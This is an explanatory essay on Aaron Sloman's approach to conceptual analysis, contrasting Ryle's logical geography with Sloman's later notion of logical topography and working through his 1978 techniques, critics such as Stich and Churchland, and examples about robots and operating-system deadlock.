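# Aaron Sloman on conceptual analysis, logical geography and logical topography

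## What did Ryle mean by logical geography, and what did Sloman want from conceptual analysis?

Conceptual analysis means working out how people use a concept, what it presupposes and how it relates to other concepts. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who became an AI researcher, holds that analysing everyday concepts such as "know", "careful" or "emotion" can reveal how minds work and help people design artificial ones. He set out the method in chapter 4 of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978). Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976) of Oxford, one of the philosophers who influenced him, wrote of the "logical geography" of concepts, meaning the logical relations among the concepts people already use. By 2007 Sloman had added a second notion, logical topography, meaning the underlying range of possible states and processes that different sets of concepts can divide up differently.

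Conceptual analysis goes back to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates asks what knowledge or justice is and finds fault with one definition after another. Such a definition states necessary and sufficient conditions, which every instance of the concept meets and nothing else does. G. E. Moore still looked for definitions of this kind in the early twentieth century, but by the middle of the century several philosophers had stopped. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no rule determines in advance what counts as a game; people call chess and football games because they find them alike in various ways. J. L. Austin studied the fine distinctions that English speakers draw without reflection, such as between doing something by accident and doing it by mistake. Ryle compared conceptual analysis to making a map.

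### Ryle's map

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) aimed "to rectify the logical geography of the knowledge which we already possess" about minds, not to add new information. He observed that teachers, magistrates, novelists and parents already judge character and intellect well enough for daily purposes, and know how to correct their mistakes. People apply words such as "careful", "stupid", "vain" and "witty" without trouble, but they cannot say how these concepts are related. Ryle compared them to people who know their way around their own parish but could not draw or read a map of it.

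Ryle placed a concept on the map by looking at the propositions that contain it and asking which other propositions they agree or conflict with, what follows from them, and what they follow from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* includes one of his later examples, a weary sailor who toils through a storm voluntarily, although reluctantly. Either adverb is fine by itself, but they seem to clash when used together, because "voluntarily" suggests that he chose the work and "reluctantly" that he did not want it. Any English speaker can use both words, but showing that the clash is only apparent takes a general account of how choice, motive and strength of desire are connected.

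A concept also has a category, or logical type, which Ryle defined as the set of ways one can legitimately operate with it. Treating a concept as if it belonged to a different category is a category mistake. In the best-known example, retold in The Philosophers' Magazine, a visitor to a university sees the libraries and laboratories, meets the students and staff, and then asks when he is going to see the University. He treats the university as one more item alongside the libraries and laboratories, when it consists of what he has already seen.

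Ryle thought that people who follow Descartes make this mistake about persons. They see someone plan, joke and solve problems, and they take the mind to be a further, non-physical thing that causes these performances. They then have to explain how something outside space can move an arm. Ryle answered that this puzzle arises from counting the mind as another item alongside the body. On his view, to call a woman intelligent is to speak of her abilities and dispositions, and someone who has described those fully has not left out some further thing. Nobody who hears that she came home in a Chevrolet and a flood of tears concludes that she came home in two things. Ryle thought that "There is a mind and a body" also joins terms of different kinds as if they were alike, though this is harder to notice.

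Ryle's diagnosis is more secure than his account of mental life. The Philosophers' Magazine replies to Ryle that when someone pictures a horse, something happens at a particular time, with a particular colour and shape, and it is hard to see how dispositions to behave could capture it. The philosopher Julia Tanney, who wrote the commentary in the 2009 edition of Ryle's book, points out that Ryle did not deny such episodes, but she grants that many readers think he played them down. One can accept that the mind is not an extra thing and still want to know what happens when somebody pictures a horse.

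### Uses, not definitions

Ryle held that most expressions shift in meaning from one setting to another, in related ways that no single formula covers. He called this systematic ambiguity, to separate it from the ambiguity of a word like "bank", whose senses are completely different. *Ryle's Conceptual Cartography* (Tanney 2024) explains that this is why it is a mistake to expect definitions from him, such as "intelligent" simply meaning "disposed to behave in such and such ways". The Philosophers' Magazine calls his position logical behaviourism, but Tanney rejects that label in her commentary.

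Tanney's own example is "mother". Suppose a surrogate gives birth to a child from another woman's egg. If a doctor asks whether the child's mother has a history of heart disease, the answer should presumably concern the egg donor. If the doctor is worried about a disease that passes to a baby in the womb, it should concern the surrogate. If someone asks without any context whether the surrogate is the child's mother, one might sensibly reply that she is and she isn't. A list of necessary and sufficient conditions would have to count only one of the women as the mother, so it would give the wrong answer in one of the two medical cases.

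People sometimes adopt definitions. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that demoted Pluto. But the astronomers were deciding how to use the word from then on, which is different from finding out how people had used it. Tanney notes that many people still insist on the original nine planets.

Ryle also expected little from studying one concept at a time. He compared philosophical problems to those of a traffic policeman, which arise when vehicles of different sorts going different ways meet at a crossroads. The philosopher therefore has to examine the concepts involved together.

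This leaves little room for theories of what happens inside people. Suppose a woman imagines that she sees a dragon. On Tanney's reading, Ryle's question about her does not require us to look for an inner picture of a dragon or to develop a theory of mental mechanisms. We already know when to accept or challenge the statement that she fancied she saw a dragon, and part of its point is that she did not see one. Sloman admired this sort of attention to language, but he also wanted a theory of the mechanisms.

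### Architectures and virtual machines

Sloman took a degree in mathematics and physics at the University of Cape Town, then wrote a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Oxford defending Immanuel Kant's view of mathematical knowledge. He was teaching philosophy at the University of Sussex in 1969 when Max Clowes, who worked on computer vision, told him that AI researchers were doing a better job of what he was attempting in his papers. Sloman (1978) recalls in his acknowledgements that he resisted for some time because he wanted to finish various drafts and a book first, but eventually saw that the best plan was to scrap them.

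Sloman argued that old questions such as how experience can support beliefs about physical objects, or how motives produce decisions, are about processes, and that philosophers had been trying to answer them with little more than common sense, logic and physics. He got a vocabulary for processes from AI. Two ideas from computing matter most for what he did next.

A system's architecture is its parts, what each part does and how the parts interact. The term applies to software as much as to hardware. Chapter 6 of Sloman's book sketches an architecture for an intelligent agent, with separate stores for beliefs, motives and resources for action, programs for perceiving and monitoring, programs for analysing past events, and a central administrative program. If the monitoring programs could no longer interrupt an action, the same components would form a different architecture with different abilities.

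A virtual machine runs on physical hardware, but people describe it in non-physical terms. A running chess program, for example, contains a board position and a set of candidate moves, and one of the events in it may be the detection of a threat to the queen. An engineer measuring voltages in the chips would not find a queen or a threat, yet the detection of the threat affects which move comes next, and hence what the hardware does. The same program could also run on a quite different computer. Sloman has since described the 1978 book as mainly about "the biological, psychological and philosophical significance of virtual machinery".

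The chess program bears on Ryle's example of the visitor because it is not an extra item beside the chips. Yet a description of how it searches for a move includes more than the moves it makes on the board. If minds are like this, one can agree with Ryle about Descartes and still ask about inner processes. A follower of Ryle may suspect that this brings back the ghost in the machine. Tanney asks in her commentary whether treating the mind as something like symbol manipulation in a computer repeats the old error of positing special causes behind behaviour. Programmers can inspect every step of a chess program, so nothing in it is occult, as the ghost was. But that does not show that ordinary words such as "thoughtful" or "careful" refer to processes of that kind, and Sloman needs a further argument to show that they do.

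### What is possible comes before what is lawful

The connection comes from the view of science in chapters 2 and 3 of the book. Sloman holds that scientists and philosophers alike are first of all concerned with what is possible and how it is possible. This differs from the common view that scientists look mainly for laws, which state what happens under what conditions. Before anyone can look for a law about some kind of thing, they need concepts with which to think of it. They also need to find out whether such things can exist, since a consistent description doesn't guarantee that. The third task is to explain how they can exist, and chapter 2 treats the three tasks in this order.

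In notes he added to the online edition, Sloman calls the discovery of new laws and correlations "shallow" science and reserves "deep" for work that extends our understanding of what there can be. He adds there that the most powerful explanations are generative, meaning that they account for whole new classes of things. He finds examples in chemistry, biology and linguistics, among other fields. A grammar, for instance, explains how people with a limited stock of words and rules for combining them can form sentences that nobody has uttered before, but it doesn't predict what anyone will say.

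Chapter 3 has a section on questions of the form "how is X possible?", which philosophers have long asked. Here Sloman draws more on Kant than on Ryle. He thinks AI addresses the same kind of question, because people who design possible minds are finding out what kinds of mind there could be and how they could work. He considers much of empirical psychology shallow. That judgement is harsh, and he conceded in the 1978 preface that his knowledge of psychology at the time came largely from the lectures and textbooks of the 1960s.

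On this view of science, the analysis of ordinary concepts is useful to science because those concepts presuppose possibilities. One example is "careful", the first word in Ryle's list of words for mental conduct. Someone who says that a waiter carried a tray of glasses carefully presupposes that people can have some idea of what might go wrong, keep track of what they are doing, and adjust it in time. The remark also presupposes that the waiter could have crossed the room carelessly. Competent speakers already know this, which is why Ryle could say that he was adding no information. But writing these presuppositions down produces a list of things that a theory of the mind must explain and that a designer must provide for. A robot that could not detect its tray tilting might still get the glasses across the room, but it would not have been careful. Sloman therefore discusses the role of conceptual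 analysis in chapter 6 before he lists the components of his agent.

Everyday concepts may embody mistakes. The Philosophers' Magazine observes that everyday physics is good enough for pushing and dropping things but gets motion wrong, and everyday talk about the mind may be useful and inaccurate in the same way. This is a bigger problem for Sloman than for Ryle, since Sloman wants to build on what the concepts presuppose. The problem is less serious when the concepts presuppose that something is possible than when they presuppose an explanation of it. Anyone can check that waiters sometimes notice a tilting tray and right it, but common sense may be wrong about how they do it.

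### The complaint about falsifiability

Hofstadter (1980) reviewed the book in the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*, and the philosopher Stephen Stich reviewed it in the *Philosophical Review* (1981). Sloman says that both criticised chapter 2 and that Stich objected to its claim that explaining how something is possible is central to science, even when no observation could falsify the explanation.

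That claim would understandably meet resistance. Karl Popper, another of Sloman's acknowledged influences, had made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, meaning that some possible observation must be able to count against it. Statements of possibility are hard to falsify. No number of white swans can disprove the statement that black swans are possible, though one black swan proves it. An explanation of how black swans are possible has the same problem, because it does not say when or where any will appear, so their absence is not evidence against it.

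Sloman had anticipated the issue. Chapter 2 has a section on unfalsifiable scientific theories, and others on how to compare explanations of possibilities, how to criticise them rationally and what empirical support they can have. In December 2014 he put Stich's review online with a reply to Stich and other critics, and he later developed the chapter's ideas in a separate paper on explaining possibilities. His introduction to the online edition, which he last revised in 2019, still puts explanations of what is possible at the centre of science.

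The strongest support for Sloman's position comes from programming. He presents building, testing and debugging computational models as a new way of explaining possibilities, and such models can fail. If someone offers a design to explain how planning is possible, and the program they build to that design cannot plan, the explanation is inadequate as it stands, whether or not Popper would have called it scientific. A program that can plan shows one way planning is possible, but we need evidence about people to show that they plan that way.

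## How does Sloman say a concept should be analysed?

Chapter 4 of Sloman's book offers sixteen techniques, lettered a to p, for people who are not sure how to begin analysing a concept. Sloman had found conceptual analysis very hard to teach and hoped that writing the procedures down would help beginners, although readers of Austin and Wittgenstein would recognise most of them. The techniques produce what he calls "reminders" of how a concept works. Organising the reminders into a theory is harder. He compares it to scientific theorising and does not claim to be able to teach it.

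### Collecting cases and comparing words

The analyst starts by collecting varied instances of the concept and similar cases that are not instances. For "imagine", Sloman's list includes imagining that you are very rich, that you are falling off a cliff, and that 39875 is the largest possible number. The last example is hard to explain if imagining is having a picture in one's head. The analyst then writes a rule to separate instances from non-instances, tests it on the collection, and asks friends for harder cases, since they have no reason to defend the rule.

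Dictionary definitions can help someone who is short of ideas, but they are too brief to explain how a concept works. They only let a reader who already has the concept attach a label to it. A thesaurus is more useful because it supplies related words, which for imagining include "suppose", "visualise", "remember" and "invent". For each pair, the analyst looks for an example that fits one word and not the other, as Austin did with "by mistake" and "by accident", and asks why. The analyst can also list what people use imagining for, such as solving a problem or foreseeing difficulties in a plan, and then ask what sort of mechanism could do all of these things.

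Sloman borrows Ryle's word "polymorphous" for concepts that cover many different kinds of instance. Driving carefully and breaking sad news carefully are different actions, but both involve watching for what might go wrong, as with the waiter and his tray. "Motive" is more difficult. Desires, purposes and attitudes all count as motives because, together with beliefs, they can explain what people decide and do. But this shifts the difficulty to the word "explain", and Sloman leaves open whether everything we call an explanation has anything significant in common. He also separates central cases of a concept from derivative ones. For example, a moody car is a derivative case of moodiness, so the analyst asks which preconditions it fails to meet that a moody person, the central case, does meet.

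### "Know" and "believe"

Another technique is to sort words into general categories such as event, process, state, ability and disposition. It sounds odd to say that apples hang on trees very slowly, because hanging is a state and only a process can be slow. The same test works on mental words. Learning the way to the station is a process, which can be slow or interrupted, and noticing a short cut is an event. Knowing the way is a state. A woman who knows it still knows it when she is asleep, and she is never halfway through knowing it. Nor can she decide to stop knowing it, as she could decide to stop trying to find it out. Sloman therefore objects to philosophers and psychologists who write of "the act of knowing". He thinks they have either failed to analyse their own concept or adopted a technical term that is bound to cause confusion.

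Believing, like knowing, is a state, so something else must distinguish them. Sloman says that a belief is a property of the person, whereas knowing also involves a relation to the world, because the person has to be right. This affects what each can explain. A woman's belief that her keys are in the drawer helps to explain why she opens it, but if she knows they are there, that also explains why she finds them.

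A lucky guess can be right, so knowing something takes more than being right about it. Sloman says that a case of knowing also involves a knower, the things known about, and a state of mind that represents them. That state must come from a source that justifies the belief, such as seeing, testing, being told or inferring. The knower may put the knowledge into words or use it to answer questions and make plans. This list is useful to a designer because a machine that stored true sentences without any link to a source would have only some of what "know" requires.

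One of Sloman's exercises is to look for examples of knowing something without believing it. One might be a nervous pupil who gives the right date for a battle but insists that he is guessing. Sloman's sketch can accommodate him because it requires a belief but not a conscious one. A harder case is someone who glances at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to show the right time. She forms a true belief from a source that people normally trust, yet most of us would not say that she knows the time. Sloman's analysis is unfinished here, because he gives good evidence as an example of a justifying relation but doesn't say how good it must be, or whether it can be good by luck.

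Sorting by category also leads Sloman to depart from Ryle, who relied heavily on dispositions. For Sloman, believing that there is a tiger in the next room does not involve any disposition to behave. If the person is also afraid of tigers, the belief and the fear together may produce a disposition to lock doors, run away or call for help. A theory of the mind therefore has to describe how states combine, as well as what people in each state tend to do.

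### Causes, tests and social role

Several of the techniques are lists of questions. The analyst asks what can bring about an instance of the concept, prevent it, make it easier or alter it, and what effects it can have. The answers can be puzzling. For example, there is something irrational about a belief caused by a desire, but not about an action caused by one. People can decide to try to get something, but they can't decide to want it. Sloman thinks that explaining such facts would extend his theory of the mind.

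The analyst also asks how anyone could tell whether a statement that uses the concept is true. An anti-semite who had good reasons to hide his attitude, and was an excellent actor, might never show it. Sloman sees no reason to expect a behavioural test for every internal state, in people or in computers. A related question is what knowledge a state requires. You can long for your mother only if you know that you have one, know that she is absent and can imagine being with her. Sloman asks whether a goldfish could long for its mother. If it couldn't, one reason would be that it lacked this knowledge. Because emotions like longing require knowledge, he rejects the common belief that intellect and emotion are quite separate.

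It can help to imagine teaching the word to a child or a foreigner, and to ask which examples would mislead them. The analyst should also ask what purpose the concept serves in a culture. Courage, shame and ownership seem to depend on social institutions, and one can try to work out what would remain of each concept without them. Wittgenstein and his followers argued that very many mental concepts, including following a rule, are essentially social. Sloman thinks they exaggerate because they did not know about computational models of mental processes, but he doesn't develop the point in the chapter. Someone who thinks that only a community can settle what counts as following a rule correctly would not be persuaded by a model of a single agent.

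### A grammar for verbs of motion

The eleventh technique is the most ambitious. The analyst looks for a small set of simpler ideas that generate a whole family of concepts when combined, rather as a grammar generates sentences. Sloman tries this on verbs of motion and lists twelve ideas:

1. Something has a position that changes.
2. Something is an agent.
3. Each moving object has a route, with a start and a finish.
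4. The agent may use an instrument.
5. Moving things have speeds.
6. The agent may be on the side that the object moves away from, or on the side that it moves towards.
7. The agent may only start the movement, or may be wholly responsible for it.
8. The agent may have a purpose.
9. Earlier movements or locations may matter, as in "retrieve".
10. There may be more than one stage.
11. The object may resist.
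12. The agent may support the object, or the object may support the agent.

To push something is to act on it from the side that it moves away from. If the agent is on the other side, the verb is "pull". Someone who pushes a cup off a table only starts its movement, while someone who pushes a pram keeps it going, and a piano may resist the push and not move at all. In carrying, the agent supports the object and travels with it. If the object supports the agent, the agent is riding. To fetch an object, the agent goes to where it is and brings it back. He can carry it or drag it, but he must go himself, because otherwise he has sent for it.

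The same ideas can also be combined into concepts that have no name. Suppose one person carries another somewhere and picks up an object there, and the second person then carries the first back to where they started. Sloman doesn't think English has a word for this, and he wonders whether it might be an obstacle race in some other culture. Yet any English speaker can understand the description, which suggests that people have the simpler ideas and ways of combining them, as well as a stock of learned verbs. A psychologist who accepts the analysis has a more definite task, which is to explain how very young children acquire these ideas and ways of combining them.

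The twelve ideas do not quite capture "push", however. Someone who kicks a ball also sets it moving by acting on the side it moves away from, but we don't call that pushing. The missing idea seems to be steady contact. Sloman allows for further ideas, so he could add it, but he gives no way to tell when such a list is complete. He also doesn't expect every concept to break down into independent pieces. He says that "believe" and "desire" need definitions that refer to each other. This is plausible, because what people do when they believe it is raining depends on whether they want to stay dry.

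### Martians who do not blush

Elaborate stories about imaginary situations can separate things that normally go together. In one of Sloman's stories, a hospital copies the bodies of patients with incurable cancer, replacing the cancer cells with healthy ones, and cremates the originals while the patients are under anaesthetic. People come home pleased with their new bodies. Sloman asks whether this is murder, and whether the person who comes home is the one who went in.

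He uses another story to argue against the view that emotions must involve felt bodily changes. In it, Martians have social institutions like ours and see, think and act much as we do, but they lack the bodily reactions that some of us feel in emotional states. They are dismayed when their plans go wrong, proud of what they achieve and envious of those who do better. A Martian who is getting too much attention feels no hot flush in the cheeks, but Sloman expects that anyone who imagines these beings in enough detail will find it natural to call that Martian embarrassed. He concludes that bodily feelings are not essential to emotion.

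He admits that this argument is not conclusive, because people's concepts differ. Mathematicians count circles as ellipses, for example, and most other people don't. Someone could insist that the Martians have only something like embarrassment. Sloman answers that this person would have to invent new terms for the Martians, which might be very hard to teach, whereas his own use of the emotion words causes him no trouble with other people. That is a reason to prefer his concept, but it does not show that everyone already has it. His story is also slanted towards his conclusion, since he describes the Martians as proud, envious and lonely before asking whether such words apply to them.

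*Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis* makes a broader objection to arguments of this kind. The paper does not object to hypothetical cases as such, but it calls using them to discover necessary truths a bad habit, because it is hard to see how considering them could give us that knowledge without experience. Sloman can reasonably rely on a story to find out how he and his readers use "embarrassed", but the story cannot establish that a creature with emotions but no bodily feelings could really exist. He later approached such questions by asking what different designs make possible.

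### What a program adds

Sloman's last technique is to write a computer program, or at least sketch one. The program might use the concept in conversation with people, and a wrong analysis should then lead to misunderstandings like those of a child learning the word. Or the programmer might try to make the program's behaviour an instance of the concept, then see whether the word fits what the program does.

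Testing an analysis on a computer can reveal gaps that are easy to miss by reflection alone. People who read an analysis of "push" already know how to use the word, so they fill in what the analysis leaves out without noticing. A computer given only the twelve ideas cannot do this, and might well describe a footballer as having pushed the ball into the net. A program can also work through an analysis with far more parts than anyone can keep in mind.

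Sloman's example of a failure is PLANNER, an AI programming language from around 1970 in which a programmer could state a goal and let the system look for stored procedures to achieve it. Some people hoped that PLANNER programs would capture the essence of having a goal or purpose, but Sloman says the programs' behaviour ended that hope. He doesn't say what was missing. One likely gap, which the label "goal" made easy to overlook, is that a PLANNER goal was little more than a request for the system to satisfy, whereas people can keep a goal for years, put it off when something urgent comes up, or give it up with regret.

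Programming languages also make it easy to include exceptions and special cases, which are awkward to express in formal grammars or systems of axioms. Sloman credits Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, with using programming languages to state analyses of concepts. He warns against demanding that everything be formal, but he thinks a formal analysis can be useful even when it is wrong. For instance, the logician's symbol for "and" ignores order, while "she fell ill and went to hospital" suggests that the illness came first. We learn something about the English word by stating the difference.

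People still have to judge whether the word fits a program, and a program's success can be hard to interpret. Present-day chatbots talk fluently about what people know and want, but nobody wrote an analysis of "know" into them, so their fluency does not confirm any such analysis.

### Research on what we already know

Sloman thinks conceptual analysis can also save scientists from wasting their time. His extreme example is a survey of what proportion of bachelors are unmarried. He thinks less obvious mistakes of the same sort could go unnoticed, such as attempts to test whether people tend to believe what those they respect tell them, whether they tend to pursue goals they think they can achieve, or whether being embarrassed involves believing that others are paying attention to you. He recalls working out the jargon in an impressive research proposal and finding that the aim was to investigate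 whether people co-operate better if they get on well together.

These hypotheses are less trivial than the bachelor survey. Respecting people may partly consist in giving weight to what they say, but researchers would still have to find out how far patients' respect for a surgeon affects what they believe about taxes. If someone can be embarrassed when alone, by remembering a foolish remark, the hypothesis about embarrassment is false rather than trivially true. Either way, a researcher needs to analyse the concept before designing the study.

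In a note added in 2001, Sloman says that conceptual analysis is often crucial to knowledge elicitation, though few people appreciate this. Knowledge elicitation means finding out what a specialist knows in order to design an expert system, a program that reproduces the specialist's judgement, for example in diagnosing a disease. It is difficult because specialists, like Ryle's villagers without a map, can do much that they cannot describe. In *Conceptual Analysis*, a short section of a later foreword, Sloman explains the difficulty more generally by saying that we are largely unconscious of how our own concepts work. In the 2001 note, he also sees a considerable overlap between conceptual analysis and Pat Hayes's Naive Physics project, which aimed to state common-sense knowledge of the physical world in formal terms.

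### Does success show that the theories are true?

Doctors can check a diagnostic program's rules against what turns out to be wrong with their patients. For everyday concepts of mind, Sloman relies on a broader argument. He holds that every concept involves some theory. Our concepts of mental states have evolved over thousands of years, and people test them whenever they gossip, interpret someone's behaviour or organise their own thoughts. In his view, the concepts could not work so well unless their theories were substantially true.

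One of Sloman's own examples counts against this. He calls Einstein's work on space and time the most striking case of conceptual analysis in physics. Einstein asked how anyone could establish that two distant events are simultaneous, and concluded that observers moving relative to one another can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The everyday concept of simultaneity presupposes one answer for everybody, yet people had used it successfully for thousands of years because the differences are too small to notice at ordinary speeds.

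Sloman accepts that common sense may have evolved mistaken theories about matter. He thinks there is less scope for such mistakes about minds, because our dealings with people are richer than our dealings with objects. But he also says that the physical world is much simpler than the mental and social world, which ought to make true theories of the mind harder to find.

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the philosopher Paul Churchland agreed that everyday psychology is a theory, and that ordinary people use it to explain and predict behaviour remarkably well, but argued that it might still be false. He compared it to alchemy. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur", and they had some control over their materials. According to Churchland, they owed this control mainly to craft lore they had learned as apprentices,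 and the theory followed the practice. Similarly, people may be good at dealing with one another without having a true theory of beliefs and desires.

Churchland added that everyday psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or learning, has hardly improved since Sophocles, and does not fit with neuroscience. He concluded that we should take seriously the possibility that science will one day discard it, including its concepts of belief and desire.

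Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, replied that a theory whose main purpose is to explain common human actions need not explain sleep. They also pointed out that some folk theories have lasted for good reason. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot or that a camel died for lack of water, and slow progress is no reason to doubt such judgments. Psychologists have also built theories with concepts much like belief and desire, and experiments have confirmed some of their surprising predictions. This success is the best reply to the comparison with alchemy, since chemists did not go on making discoveries with the alchemists' concept of spirits.

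Still, something other than truth can explain why a concept is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the example of "weed". Weeds exist and gardeners need the word, but it groups plants in a way that doesn't help botanists. Some everyday mental concepts could be like that.

Sloman has a partial defence, because if ordinary concepts mostly presuppose possibilities rather than laws, everyday beliefs about how people generally behave can be wrong without discrediting the concepts. *The Science of Psychology*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the common belief that venting anger relieves it, though research has found that venting tends to leave people angrier. The researchers still needed the concept of anger to discover this.

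Common sense can be wrong about possibilities as well. The same chapter reports that most people think nobody would confess to a crime they hadn't committed unless tortured, yet false confessions are surprisingly common. The defence also doesn't resolve Churchland's deeper doubt about whether beliefs exist. If they don't, "People can act on their beliefs" is false, even though it states a possibility.

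The success of everyday psychology is good evidence that our words mark real differences between people. For example, someone who knows the way to the station is more likely to get there than someone who is guessing. This success is much weaker evidence about what produces those differences. It also doesn't help us choose between concepts that work equally well. Two friends could gossip for years without discovering that only one of them thinks embarrassment requires a bodily feeling.

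## What is logical topography, and how does it differ from logical geography?

A logical topography, in Sloman's terms, is a range of possible states, such as the states that people and Martians can be in. A logical geography consists of the logical relations among someone's concepts. The two friends could agree about everything that happens to the people they know, including who blushes and when, and still disagree about whether a Martian who never blushes can be embarrassed. For one of them, "she is embarrassed" implies that she feels something in her body, and for the other it doesn't. They therefore have different logical geographies, though they share a logical topography.

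In February 2007 Sloman added a note to the end of chapter 4 pointing readers to a web page on conceptual analysis, Ryle's logical geography and "a possibly deeper notion" of logical topography. In a footnote to *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), he wrote that several logical geographies may be consistent with one logical topography. Similarly, two governments could draw different county boundaries across the same hills, though a boundary that follows a ridge may be more useful than one that cuts across it.

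### Deadlock

The footnote belongs to a passage about the design stance, a term Sloman takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who adopts this stance asks what design would let a system do what it does, and defines the system's states by what can happen when that design is running. Sloman compares this with the study of operating systems, which share a computer's resources among other programs. Different sorts of operating system can have different sorts of deadlock and face different sorts of outside attack.

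In a deadlock, programs wait for each other forever. One might hold the printer and wait for a file, while another holds the file and waits for the printer. This can't happen if the operating system finishes each program before it starts the next. It also can't happen if every program has to get the file before it asks for the printer, because then no program holds the printer while it waits for the file. An engineer can work this out from the designs before anyone has seen a deadlock.

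One team of engineers might say that a program "hangs" whenever it stops making progress. Another might separate deadlock from starvation, in which a program waits forever because the system keeps serving others first. The two teams are using different logical geographies for the same logical topography. The second team's distinction is more useful for repairs, since stopping one of the programs involved can end a deadlock, whereas starvation calls for a fairer queue.

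### Six kinds of robot

Even a simple topography can be divided up in many ways. Take an example that is not Sloman's. Suppose a delivery robot may or may not be able to plan its trips, keep a record of them, and review past trips for mistakes. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. But a robot can't review trips it has no record of, which rules out two of the eight and leaves six kinds of robot.

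Any group of these six kinds could have its own word. Each kind is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible groups, including the empty group and the group of all six. A language will have words for only a few of them. Suppose people in one town call a robot "thoughtful" if it plans, and people in another town use the word only if it both plans and reviews.

| Plans | Keeps records | Reviews | "Thoughtful" in the first town | "Thoughtful" in the second town |
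|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the second town, calling a robot thoughtful implies that it keeps records. In the first town it doesn't, because a robot that plans counts as thoughtful there even if it keeps no records. Ryle's maps show implications like these, so the towns have different logical geographies. But in both towns every robot that reviews its trips also keeps records, whatever people call it, and that fact is part of the logical topography.

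The towns might argue about whether a robot that plans and keeps records, but never reviews, is really thoughtful, and inspecting the robot would not settle the argument. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, holds that once we can define more precise concepts in different ways, it is pointless to ask which definitions are correct. Some groupings are still better than others. Few people would want a word for robots that have either all three capabilities or none, but a word for robots that review would be useful to someone who wants robots that can learn from a wrong turn.

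One real disagreement of this kind is over the word "deliberative". Sloman describes simple systems in which a threat triggers two competing responses, fighting and fleeing, and one wins. Other systems can construct several possible sequences of actions, compare them and store one for later. Some researchers call both kinds deliberative. Sloman objects that this obscures important differences in design, because the second kind needs somewhere to build and keep descriptions of things that aren't happening.

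Sloman also gives an example that could be mistaken for a disagreement over words. He was surprised to read, in a collection on artificial consciousness, that a purely reactive robot heading for a target would be helpless if an obstacle got in its way. He had been teaching students for years how such robots can go round obstacles. Unless the writer meant something unusually narrow by "reactive", the claim was wrong about what is possible. The distinction between logical topography and logical geography helps to separate disputes about what is possible from disputes about words.

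### Theory before definition

In 1978 Sloman worked mainly from everyday words to the mechanisms that might lie behind them. By 1999, when he gave the talk that became *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, he recommended starting with a theory of the architecture that explains as many phenomena as possible, and then using it to generate concepts of the states and processes that the architecture allows. He calls it a common error to believe that we have to define our concepts before looking for explanatory theories.

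Sloman's reason comes from the history of science. He points out that physicists discovered what they had to explain as they developed their theories and techniques, rather than first identifying electromagnetic phenomena and then looking for a theory of them. Nothing in the appearance of lightning, compass needles and rainbows suggests that they belong together, so a definition written in advance would probably have left something out.

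Existing concepts are sometimes enough to explain an observation. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives the example of a beam that doesn't balance at its midpoint because its thickness varies, which anyone who can think about thickness could work out. To explain how magnets behave, people needed a new concept, for a property they could not observe. But once theorists may introduce undefined terms, the number of theories they could consider grows enormously, and in 2008 Sloman knew of no work in AI that had modelled how people extend their concepts and theories together. He suggests that learners may need to identify what they do and don't already know, and let that guide them. Conceptual analysis is one way of finding this out, so it is still useful when the theory comes first.

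The change since 1978 was also less abrupt than it may sound. Sloman's twelve ideas for verbs of motion already generated concepts that have no name in English. In the same chapter, he said he believed a small set of concepts could define all those related to attention, but that establishing this would require a fairly detailed model of a person who perceives, reasons and plans. His source of basic ideas changed. He got the twelve from verbs that English speakers already use, and he later hoped to get others from the components of a design.

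Sloman and Chrisley, in *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), argue that designing, constructing and interacting with artificial systems can also help us develop our concepts. For example, people can use the word "mistake" for years without having to decide whether it covers a delay at a closed road, but a programmer writing the review program for a delivery robot has to decide this.

### Iron, jade and fleas

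Sloman expects a good theory of the mind to extend and refine our present concepts rather than eliminate them. He compares it to the theory of matter. After physicists worked out the structure of atoms, people still talked about iron, carbon and water, but they also acquired the concept of an isotope, for atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, and learned of new elements and new states of matter. Scientists had some of the new concepts before they found any examples. When Henry Moseley ordered the elements by nuclear charge in 1913, gaps in the sequence revealed missing elements, including number 43, which nobody found until 1937.

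A theory of matter doesn't settle every question about words. Chemical analysis showed that the stones people call jade are two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Chemists could have kept the word for one, but jewellers still use it for both.

Iron and water are also favourable examples. The ancient theory that everything consists of earth, air, fire and water did not survive, since air is a mixture, fire is a process, and none of the four is an element. Sloman suggests that introspection may give us as naive a view of our minds as ancient perceptions of those four gave of the physical world. If so, we might keep our everyday words for mental states while giving up much of what we believe about them. We can't work out from the history of chemistry which mental concepts will turn out to be like "iron" and which like "element" in its ancient sense.

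Sloman points out another limit of the comparison. There is only one physical world, with one architecture that scientists describe at many levels, but there are many kinds of mind. Physicists who disagree about the structure of matter are like two ethologists who disagree about the mind of a gorilla, because they are studying the same thing. An ethologist who studies gorillas and one who studies fleas can give different accounts without disagreeing. Iron is the same in a flea as in a chimpanzee, but Sloman says awareness is very different in the two animals. If the flea has only mechanisms that respond automatically to triggers, any concept that involves comparing possible futures does not apply to it.

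Even one person's architecture may change over their life. Sloman thinks the higher levels of human control develop over many years, and he criticises researchers who define an architecture as fixed. Concepts that fit a woman of forty may therefore not have fitted her at birth. Unlike a physicist asking what kinds of matter there are, someone asking what kinds of mental state there are must first say which architecture they mean.

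### How far does this go beyond Ryle?

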